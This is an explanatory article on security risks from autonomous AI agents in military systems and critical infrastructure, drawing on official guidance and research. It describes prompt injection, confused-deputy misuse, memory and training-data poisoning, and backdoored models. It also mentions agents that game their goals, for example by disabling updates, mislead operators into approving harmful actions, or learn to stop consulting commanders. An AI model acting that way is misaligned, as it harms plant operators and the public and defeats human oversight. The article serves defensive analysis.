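# Security risks from autonomous software agents in military systems and critical infrastructure

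## Software agents, control systems and their adversaries

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out without asking a person to approve each one. Armed forces and the operators of power grids, waterworks, nuclear plants and satellites have started giving agents access to their networks, and in some cases to physical equipment such as pumps, heaters and switches. An attacker can take control of one of these agents to use its access, or run their own agent against the same networks. States and lone saboteurs were attacking control systems long before anyone connected a language model to one. Much of the risk of using an agent in these settings comes from the equipment around it, which is old, slow to change and often unable to verify who sent a command.

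### What makes a program an agent

The simplest way to automate the pump that fills a water tank is to start it when the level falls below two metres and stop it when the level reaches four. This is fixed automation. An engineer made every choice in advance, often in ladder logic, a programming notation that looks like a wiring diagram, and another engineer can read the program and work out everything it will do. By the definition above, fixed automation barely counts as an agent, because it observes and acts but makes no choices of its own.

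A learned controller replaces the written rule with one that a computer has worked out from data or simulation. Engineers might train it over thousands of simulated days by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It could learn to pump at night when electricity is cheap, or to fill the tank before a hot afternoon. Its inputs and outputs are numbers, not language. Because nobody wrote the rule down, engineers can't simply read it. They find out how the controller behaves mostly by testing it, and the tests cover only the situations they thought to try.

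An LLM agent uses a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do, and connects it to tools, data and memory. An agent asked why a pump keeps cutting out may search the maintenance records, pull last month's readings, check them against the manual and file a work order. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement. At each turn, the model selects one action. A surrounding program, the runner, validates the action, executes it and returns the result, which is added to the history the model sees on its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.

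That design makes an LLM agent much more flexible than the pump rule, but its behavior is much harder to guarantee. The same request can produce different actions because engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output. And because the input is text, anything the agent reads can affect what it does next, including instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection.

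*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. It considers them too unreliable because they can produce plausible but false readings or recommendations, a risk that exists even without an attacker.

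### How a control system works

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Its basic unit is the control loop, which consists of a sensor, a controller, an actuator and a physical process. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, the sensor measures a physical property of the process, the controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and the actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. In a water tank with a pump, the sensor is a level gauge, the actuator is the pump and the process is the water rising and falling. An aircraft on autopilot has the same four parts.

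The controller is very often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, computes outputs and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. These control loops run on cycles of milliseconds to minutes. An LLM that needs several seconds to reply is too slow for a fast loop, and CISA warns that AI systems in general may not meet OT's timing requirements.

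Human operators work one level up, where they watch the process and change set points through a screen called the human-machine interface. They learn about the plant mostly from this screen, so false information on it can do as much harm as a false command to the pump. NIST lists both as possible incidents.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to describe control systems and the networks connected to them as a stack of layers, from the physical equipment up to the office. CISA's guidance gives examples of established or potential AI uses at each layer.

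| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control software for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide management systems, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
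| 4 and 5: office and business networks | Ordinary IT | LLMs and AI agents for workflow, threat detection across IT and OT |

On this account, LLMs typically stay at the top of the control hierarchy, away from physical equipment such as pumps. This gives only limited protection, because an attack confined to office systems can still stop physical operations. In May 2021, criminals encrypted the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. NIST found no evidence that the ransomware directly affected the company's operational technology, but the company shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain any possible damage.

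Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the main controller does. On a water tank, this might be a float switch that cuts power to the pump before the tank overflows. In a refinery or chemical works, it is a full system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Designers historically kept the safety system physically and logically apart from everything else so that a fault in the controller could not spread to it. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which gives operators better information but also gives an intruder a possible route from one to the other. A plant with an independent safety system can survive a bad decision by a software agent, or by someone who has taken over the agent, as long as neither can reach the safety system.

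### Why office security does not carry over

Security problems are harder to fix in operational technology (OT) than in an office network, where technicians can patch, restart or replace the affected equipment. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and a restart that would briefly interrupt office work can halt production. Both the vendor and the operator must test a software update before it is installed. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the lifetime of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes lifecycles of decades. Some of this hardware lacks the memory or processing power to run encryption or keep proper logs. An active scan for weaknesses can also knock an old device offline.

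The weakness that matters most for agents is in the protocols that devices use to exchange readings and commands. According to NIST, many of these protocols have no authentication at any level. A PLC using such a protocol cannot check whether a well-formed command to stop a pump came from the control room. CISA guidance from February 2026, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, says that secure industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades but many operators still use the old ones.

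In a plant like that, access to a device depends on whether it can be reached over the network. This worked tolerably well when OT networks were isolated, but companies have since linked them to business systems and opened them to remote maintenance. An operator who connects an agent to such a network, perhaps only to read a few sensors, may therefore also give it the ability to command every device the network reaches, even if its instructions cover only the sensors.

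OT has defences that office systems lack. Physical processes often move slowly enough for people to react, and experienced staff can sometimes run a plant by hand. Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium producer, switched to manual operation when ransomware encrypted its files in March 2019.

### Bad luck and bad intent

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can put something into it, take something out or change its behaviour. The tank's attack surface includes the level gauge, the PLC, the operator's screen, the laptop that the maintenance contractor plugs in, and the office network if there is any path from it to the control system. If an agent has access to the plant's records, those records are also part of the attack surface.

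To judge how serious a long list of exposed points is, an analyst needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they already know and what they can already reach. Zhou and colleagues carefully define an attacker who has a network path to a PLC, a general description of the process and a harmful goal, but does not know which protocol the PLC uses or how its program works. The study does not cover how the attacker got onto the network. Results from such an experiment hold for the attacker it assumes, and a reader considering a stronger or weaker one has to adjust them.

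Engineers have protected plants against failure for a very long time, and it is tempting to treat an attack as one more kind of failure. NIST does list adversaries alongside accidents, structural faults and natural disasters as sources of threat. But the arithmetic is different. Suppose that fault $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes loss $L_i$. Against chance, the designer faces an expected loss of

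$$\sum_i p_i L_i$$

and a fault with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the sum unless the loss is enormous. Against an attacker who knows the plant, the designer has to plan for

$$\max_{i \in A} L_i$$

where $A$ is the set of faults that the attacker can bring about. The probabilities have dropped out. What remains is the worst thing on the list, and the threat model is what says which things are on it.

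Redundancy protects better against wear and tear than against deliberate attack. If each of two controllers fails on one day in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail together on one day in a million. But if they are the same model and run the same software, an attack that disables one will probably disable the other, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. It can also fail without an attack if the failures share a cause. In August 2006 the operator of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor by hand after unresponsive PLCs, which had duplicates, caused two water pumps to fail.

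A learned controller that behaves well in 9,999 of 10,000 random trials is fairly reliable under chance conditions such as weather. Those trials don't measure how reliable it is against an attacker, who will deliberately search for the conditions that make it fail.

This describes the worst case. Real attackers misunderstand plants, run out of time and set off alarms, and several of the attacks below did much less harm than they could have. But designers can't rely on attackers making mistakes.

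### Attacks that came before agents

Individuals as well as states can attack control systems. In 2000, a man who had failed to get a job with the local government in Maroochy Shire, Australia, interfered with its sewage pumping stations on as many as 46 occasions. According to NIST, he released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in July 2010, was far more specialised. It spread indiscriminately, but its payload acted only on control systems set up for particular industrial processes. It targeted the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium and damaged some of them.

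On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to customers of several Ukrainian electricity distributors, in what NIST describes as the first known cyberattack on a power grid. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reported that over 225,000 customers lost power. In December 2016, a second attack used the first malware known to have been written specifically for grid equipment and blacked out the customers of one substation outside Kyiv for about an hour.

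The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the last line of defence against explosions and toxic releases. The system's three redundant processors detected a mismatch in their code and shut the plant down safely. Redundancy protected the plant from an attacker in this case, but no one can now assume that attackers will leave safety systems alone because tampering with them is reckless.

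A cyber attack hit the American satellite operator Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their broadband, and that the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Viasat found no sign that anyone had compromised the satellite itself, and it says the government users it managed directly were unaffected. The military effect is less clear. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file at NATO's affiliated cyber defence centre, cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. It also cites press reports in which US officials blamed the Russian military.

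The most recent well-documented case is from Poland, where attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. The farms lost contact with the grid operators who supervise them but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy the organisation's data. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to the farms to put generation at risk, but that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

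In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the attack had also hit a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. There the attackers did stop physical equipment, shutting down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators recovered quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

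Maintenance was under way at the plant that day, so its staff attributed the stoppage to a mistake by the contractor's engineers and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day, and its analysis then took more than three months. To staff in a control room, an attack can look exactly like somebody's error, which is a reason for caution about any count of attacks on infrastructure, including a count of zero.

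Analysts still disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska could not determine whether the group analysts call Sandworm, which was behind earlier destructive attacks in Ukraine, was involved.

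In the Polish case, CERT Polska concluded that an LLM had probably written much of one data-destroying script, the one at the manufacturing company, partly because the code contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The script was not very good, and a shortcut meant to speed it up made it slower. Using a model to write a script involves less autonomy than letting an agent choose its own actions on a network.

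## How an agent adds to the attack surface

An agent adds a language model, a memory, tools, credentials for using them, and usually some outside suppliers' software to a network. Its designer relies on each of these parts to behave in a particular way, and an attacker can try to corrupt any of them. The main official analysis of these risks is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in May 2026 with its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand).

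*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the agent component under attack, because the usual labels group attacks that need different defences. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory and a distorted input to its model may both count as "adversarial inputs", but a filter for one won't catch the other.

### Inputs and prompt injection

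An agent's inputs include the user's request and every email, web page, manual and tool result that reaches the model as text. The designer trusts the model to obey the user and treat the rest as information. Chu gives the intended order of authority as developer, operator, user and, last, the environment. Most agents give text from the environment far more authority than that, and Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to this error.

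In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system may get an interview by hiding an instruction in a CV.

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind the form runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same fix fails for prompt injection because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a program separate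 commands from data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, and as David C points out, nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

Developers try to add the distinction with labels that mark each passage as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label a passage carried. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. The probes gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being its reasoning,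 and only 2% of being user text. The model was registering the source of a passage by its style, which an attacker controls, and largely ignoring the developer's label. The same measure predicted which of 1,000 attacks on agents would succeed.

Better training might narrow this gap, but there is a mathematical argument that it can't close it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a classifier that sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must decide whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is

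$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the best classifier is still wrong one time in a hundred. Some overlap is certain at the model's first stage, because the word "the" becomes the same list of numbers in a command as in a letter. Deeper in the network, where context changes the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it. The probe results make that a reasonable assumption for current models.

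The theorem shows only that no defense inside the model can guarantee that every prompt injection will fail. This is a weaker claim than saying prompt injection is unsolvable. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply where separate software decides which actions to allow.

Even if prompt injection were completely solved, an agent could still be deceived. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can distort an agent's picture of the world by feeding it false or selective evidence, without giving it any instruction. An agent that fills a tank based on a false level reading is still following its orders. This risk matters more in a plant than in an office because much of what a plant's agent reads is measurements.

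### Tools, credentials and the confused deputy

Tools let an agent act on a wrong answer. The designer trusts each tool to work as described and to return facts. But the agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and ASD's ACSC warns that it more often picks tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's output also goes back into the model as text, so a corrupted tool can inject instructions.

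An agent identifies itself to other systems with credentials, such as keys and tokens, and the owners of those systems trust that whoever presents them is the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists four threats, including theft, in which an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere. Organisations make this easier when they leave keys unchanged for long periods or share one key among several agents. The thief can then access everything the credential allows, which is often much more than the agent's task requires.

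An attacker often doesn't have to steal anything, because the agent will use its own access on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original case. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user asked it to save debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had permission to change the file, the user didn't, and it made the change at the user's request.

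In the simplest case, an agent can give an ordinary employee information that the employee isn't allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for every colleague's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. To prevent this, the agent should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

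That remedy may not help with the case in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. The user may well be allowed to make payments, so a check on the user's permissions could pass. The payment system can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email rather than from the user.

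Designers can fix a compiler's mistake, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk they can reduce but not remove. They should therefore estimate the harm from a successful injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This rule is pessimistic, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will behave.

### The model, its training data and its memory

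Most operators will get their model from a supplier and trust it to behave in service as it did in tests. Someone who can tamper with the training data can make it behave differently. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a poisoned industrial model that misclassifies safety-critical faults, and another that behaves normally until it receives a particular input, which tests are unlikely to include. Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove this kind of hidden behavior. Every plant that uses the model inherits the flaw, and adding a second agent built on the same model is little protection because it has the same flaw, as a second identical controller would.

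Training data can also leak. CISA and its partners note that gathering a plant's operational data in one place helps an attacker plan a more precise attack. Measurements such as pressures and flow rates, which normally lose their value quickly, may stay accessible for much longer once a model has been trained on them.

Memory lets a brief attack have lasting effects. An agent that keeps notes between tasks later treats them as reliable background, even if they came from a document that nobody checked. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) showed that the assistants tested often stored false memories planted through a document or web page, and that these memories could lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations. Chu explains that defenders would struggle to notice such an attack because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, the harm begins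 with an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover these attacks. It also found that agents designed to save and recall more were easier to exploit, although this design makes an agent more useful over months of maintenance work.

### Other agents, outside components and logs

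Many systems divide work among several agents, and their designers trust each one to pass on accurate results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, which makes a chain of agents a good way to disguise a hostile request, since later agents receive it from another agent in the system and not directly from the attacker. The paper also identifies a failure that needs no attacker, in which an operator stops a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. In a plant, someone who believes they have switched off the automation may have switched off only the agent supervising it.

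Third-party components include tools, plug-ins and whole agents from other suppliers. The buyer trusts that each component is what it appears to be and that the supplier hasn't changed it since. ASD's ACSC describes attackers who publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones, and agents that load new packages while running. A bad component can do anything its permissions allow. CISA reports that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Plant operators may not know they have bought this AI, and its connection can link a formerly isolated device to outside networks.

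Agents can make logs less useful for detecting attacks in two ways. First, an agent acting for an attacker still uses its own name and valid credentials, so its log entries look normal. Second, an LLM that checks logs for intruders reads text that intruders can influence. *SecureCAI* (2026) lists this among six routes of attack on AI assistants for security staff. A successful attacker might persuade the assistant to report that nothing is wrong.

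### Five kinds of risk, and some that need no attacker

ASD's ACSC and its partners group the risks under five headings and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

An attacker who compromises a tool that an agent uses can inherit the agent's access. For example, an organisation might give a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and review those permissions only at launch. Other agents might come to rely on its output. An attacker who then compromised a minor tool that the agent uses could change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

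Flaws in design and configuration can let an attacker move from one agent to others. For example, an agent that sorts customer support tickets might use an outside scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly and that received wide access at start-up. If an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

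An agent's behaviour can add to the attack surface. Suppose an agent that installs software patches can write to almost any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the IT group authorised to make such requests.

The structure of a multi-agent system can turn a small flaw into a wider failure. For example, a flaw in how agents divide their work can make them plan the same tasks repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then start producing false output, which others accept. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, causing further failures.

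**Accountability.** If several agents each make a small part of the decision about a payment and the logs are fragmented, nobody can establish which agent or design choice was at fault when the result is wrong.

The categories overlap. The agencies file the patching agent under behaviour, but it did what it was told. The fault was that it had too much access and obeyed someone who had too little, which makes it another confused deputy. The scenarios are also set in offices, because the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for IT systems, even though they expect agents to operate across critical infrastructure and defence. In those settings, an agent could cause damage that can't be reversed the way a refund can, such as a burst water main.

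The structural scenario begins with a bug, and an attacker becomes involved late or not at all. ASD's ACSC gives a purer example of a failure without an adversary, in which an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system achieves the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The example is relevant to plant managers, who have good reasons to dislike restarts and would naturally write down "keep it running" as the goal. Without the updates, the plant would be vulnerable to an attacker who arrives months later.

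Small mistakes can also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues add that the errors usually aren't independent, because later steps rely on information that includes earlier mistakes. A model can also become less accurate over time because the plant changes and the training data no longer describes it, which CISA calls drift. Frequent false alarms from such a system distract operators, and operators who rely on a good one for a long time can lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

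### A fictional water utility

Suppose a town's water utility installs an LLM agent to help run its pumps. Each night the agent reads the day's maintenance reports from staff and two contractors. It compares them with tank readings and proposes the water levels at which each pump should start and stop. An operator reviews the proposals in the morning, and a gateway program sends the approved settings to the PLCs.

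| Part | What the utility trusts | Worst consequence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance reports | The text is honest and contains only information | The agent proposes settings chosen by an outsider, and a tank empties or overflows |
| Tank readings | The numbers match the water | Sensible settings for the wrong conditions; pumps run dry and burn out |
| Model | It will behave as it did in tests | Bad proposals in a rare emergency, such as a burst main, when staff most need good ones |
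| Memory | Stored notes about each pump are true | One false note distorts proposals for months, even after someone deletes the report it came from |
| Gateway and its credential | Only approved settings for these pumps pass through | Someone stops every pump in the town, and low pressure lets contaminated water into the pipes |
| Forecasting plug-in from a supplier | The supplier's updates are genuine | An intruder gains whatever access the agent has |
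| Operator's review | The operator can recognise a bad proposal | Approval becomes routine and a harmful setting goes through with a signature |
| Logs | They show who changed what, and why | Staff blame the wrong cause, restore service, and the failure returns |

The risk here depends mainly on the gateway, though the utility's managers would probably call it low because the agent only makes suggestions. If the gateway accepts only start and stop levels within a safe range, an attacker with full control of the agent can waste electricity and wear out pumps but can't drain a tank. If the gateway's credential gives access to the whole control network and the agent can obtain that credential, the operator's review protects very little, because an attacker can bypass it.

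Human review of an agent's proposals is weaker than it looks. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, reports that agents have misled people into approving harmful actions by giving polished, confident explanations. An operator who has seen two hundred good proposals in a row, each with a clear explanation, is not well placed to notice that the next one is harmful.

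A risk assessment for such a system can easily cover only accidents. CISA's fictional example involves an AI system that predicts generator failures. The example includes a requirement to protect the data, but the only risk it includes is that a wrong prediction leads the owner to replace equipment too early. An attacker would prefer the opposite error, where the system reports a failing generator as healthy.

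### Why a low failure rate misleads

Imagine that the utility tests its agent against hostile maintenance reports and finds that each one succeeds 0.5% of the time. That sounds tolerable. But if every attempt has probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 99.3%. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt. If the defence failed a tenth as often, with $p = 0.0005$, the attacker would still have a 39% chance over 1,000 attempts. To bring that down to 1%, the utility would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. Sending text costs almost nothing, so a thousand attempts is not many against an agent that reads email or web pages.

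The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make its estimate too high or too low. A thousand copies of the same bad report might all fail for the same reason, so the true risk would be lower than the formula gives. But a capable attacker would change the text after each failure, so $p$ would rise as they went. If they can obtain the same model, they can practise on their own copy, and the first attempt the utility sees may already work.

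The average may also hide the problem. A 0.5% success rate could mean that each of 200 kinds of attack works once in 200 tries, or that one kind always works and the other 199 never do. The test score is the same, but in the second case an attacker who finds the right kind needs only one attempt. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

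Repeated attempts can also help defenders. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their approach on the real system, and failed tool calls could reveal them early. A utility that investigates the first strange proposal may prevent many later ones. An attacker who takes control of the agent also still has to know which settings would do harm.

### What threat analysis leaves out

Threat analysis shows which failures are possible and how far they could spread, but not how often they happen, so it doesn't give the utility a probability for any row of its table. The 0.5% above is invented. A real assessment would need a measured figure, along with the number of hostile reports the utility is likely to receive.

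Official sources mostly collect judgements. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence in January 2026, it wrote that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" (CAISI, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new kinds of threat and that worry about this is holding back adoption. That is good evidence of what the respondents believe. OWASP goes further, saying that the risks it lists have already happened to early users. It names incidents, but a list of incidents doesn't show how common they are.

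The research literature is uneven too. In Chu's survey, only 6.3% of the entries concern slow or dormant attacks on links between agents, outside components and oversight, which Chu considers the most severe threats. Chu alone assigned the papers to categories, so the share is approximate. The survey also found no benchmark for attacks that unfold across sessions. Dash and colleagues have since published one for memory poisoning, in June 2026, but it measures only how often attempted attacks succeed. It doesn't measure how often anyone attempts them against a water utility, and utilities that mistake attacks for errors won't be able to supply that figure.

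## The NATO design for military agents and the systems now in service

In 2016, a NATO research group called IST-152 set out to design a software agent that could defend the computers aboard a vehicle, ship or drone. The group assumed that an attack had already succeeded, so the lack of attack statistics matters less to its design. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) describe the result in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, which updates a version from 2018. They call it the first reference architecture for such agents, meaning a general plan that different builders can follow so that their products work together. The US Army has since put defensive agents on its own networks, though under human supervision, which the NATO group expected to be unavailable in battle.

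### A defender that may be alone

Kott and colleagues assume, with good reason, that enemy malware will get into NATO's vehicles and weapons. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses an enemy could use to disrupt a mission. The group expects the agent to find malware that is already inside and then destroy it or limit the damage, rather than keep intruders out.

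On an ordinary network, sensors send their data to a central team, which investigates and makes repairs remotely. That often won't work for a vehicle in combat. The enemy may jam its radio, or the crew may have to stop transmitting to avoid revealing their position. The crew probably don't have the time or skill to fight malware, and a drone has no crew. So the agent has to detect an attack, choose a response and carry it out alone. Kott and colleagues still want a human controller to be able to watch, direct and change the agent whenever there is a connection.

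The NATO design also assumes that enemy malware will expect a defending agent and try to find and destroy it, so the agent has to hide. It should run outside the operating system it protects, where malware that has taken over that system can't see it or feed it false information. It should also disguise its messages as ordinary traffic, and sometimes send none at all.

The need to stay hidden limits how much analysis the agent can do, because using more memory or processing power, or sending more messages, makes it easier to find. Hiding also makes the agent harder for its own side to inspect. The design requires the agent to send data on request so that its controller can judge whether it is still trustworthy. But an agent captured by the enemy could send data that makes it look trustworthy, so the controller would need an independent way to check.

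### How the agent would work

Kott and colleagues divide the agent's work into five functions: sensing, planning, action, collaboration and learning. In their main example, malware reaches a parked military vehicle through the equipment that mechanics plug in for maintenance.

The agent senses by collecting data from the vehicle's computers and from itself, and comparing them with patterns it has learned. In the example, it detects that the vehicle's management system has started probing the rest of the network, which that system does not normally do. To plan, the agent searches a stock of possible responses and proposes several. A separate step ranks them by cost, speed and risk, removes any that don't suit the situation and adds precautions. The agent then acts, and checks whether each step happened and whether it had the intended effect.

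Agents on the vehicle's other systems can collaborate. They have to authenticate one another and share only what the task needs, so that an enemy who captures one agent doesn't get all the information the others hold. They can work under a master agent or as equals. A group of equals has no single point of failure but is harder to coordinate. In the example, the agents warn each other, reject unexpected changes and isolate their systems, and the mechanics find the malware before the vehicle leaves camp. In the field, the agents might have to keep a damaged vehicle running, or bring it back with very little human help.

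The group is least sure about the agent's learning function. An agent could learn nothing during a mission, record what it sees for later, or change its own behaviour as it goes. Enemy malware changes quickly, which favours the last option. But an agent that changes its behaviour is no longer the one that was tested, and Kott and colleagues say that armed forces would need new ways to certify it. They also worry that an agent might learn that asking headquarters for help is usually pointless. An enemy who jammed the radio for long enough would in effect train the agent to stop consulting its commanders.

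An appendix by Guarino, Komárková and Rowell shows how hard it is to write down what such an agent should want. Their deliberately simple agent manages decoy servers that lure attackers away from real ones. It learns by trying to increase a reward:

$$R = a\,\frac{E_{\text{decoy}}}{E_{\text{real}}} + b\,\frac{\Delta S}{S} + c\,\frac{C_{\text{true}}}{C_{\text{false}}}$$

The first fraction compares attacks on decoys with detected attacks on real servers. The second is the share of computing resources that an action frees, and it is negative if the action uses resources instead. The third compares justified calls for help with false alarms. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the importance of each fraction.

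Each fraction makes sense, but an attacker could exploit the first by sending thousands of harmless probes to the decoys. The agent's reward would rise, and one serious attack on a real server would hardly lower it. The third fraction favours an agent that calls for help only when it is certain, and it is undefined for an agent that has never raised a false alarm. The reward was a teaching example that nobody proposed to deploy, but a real agent would also need a reward, and an enemy would look for similar gaps in it.

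### Acting too soon or too late

The agent may delete or quarantine software, which could break the vehicle's computers. Kott and colleagues accept this risk because, in a war, the enemy may kill people if the agent does nothing. They require the agent to weigh the two harms but give no formula for doing so.

The simplest version of the comparison goes like this. Let $q$ be the probability that a suspicious program really is malware, $H_{\text{act}}$ the harm from removing the program, and $H_{\text{wait}}$ the harm if it is malware and the agent leaves it alone. If removal always works, the agent should act when

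$$q > \frac{H_{\text{act}}}{H_{\text{wait}}}$$

If losing the vehicle would be 20 times as bad as losing a program, the agent should remove a program whenever it is more than 5% sure that the program is malicious. But when it is only about 5% sure, about 19 of every 20 programs it removes will be harmless. That might be sensible under fire, but it would be foolish in a barracks, where a technician can inspect the program.

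The comparison also assumes that the enemy hasn't manipulated the estimate $q$. An enemy who can't destroy a vehicle's navigation software might be able to make it look suspicious, so that the agent removes it. Raising the agent's threshold makes this harder but also makes it easier for an enemy to hide from the agent.

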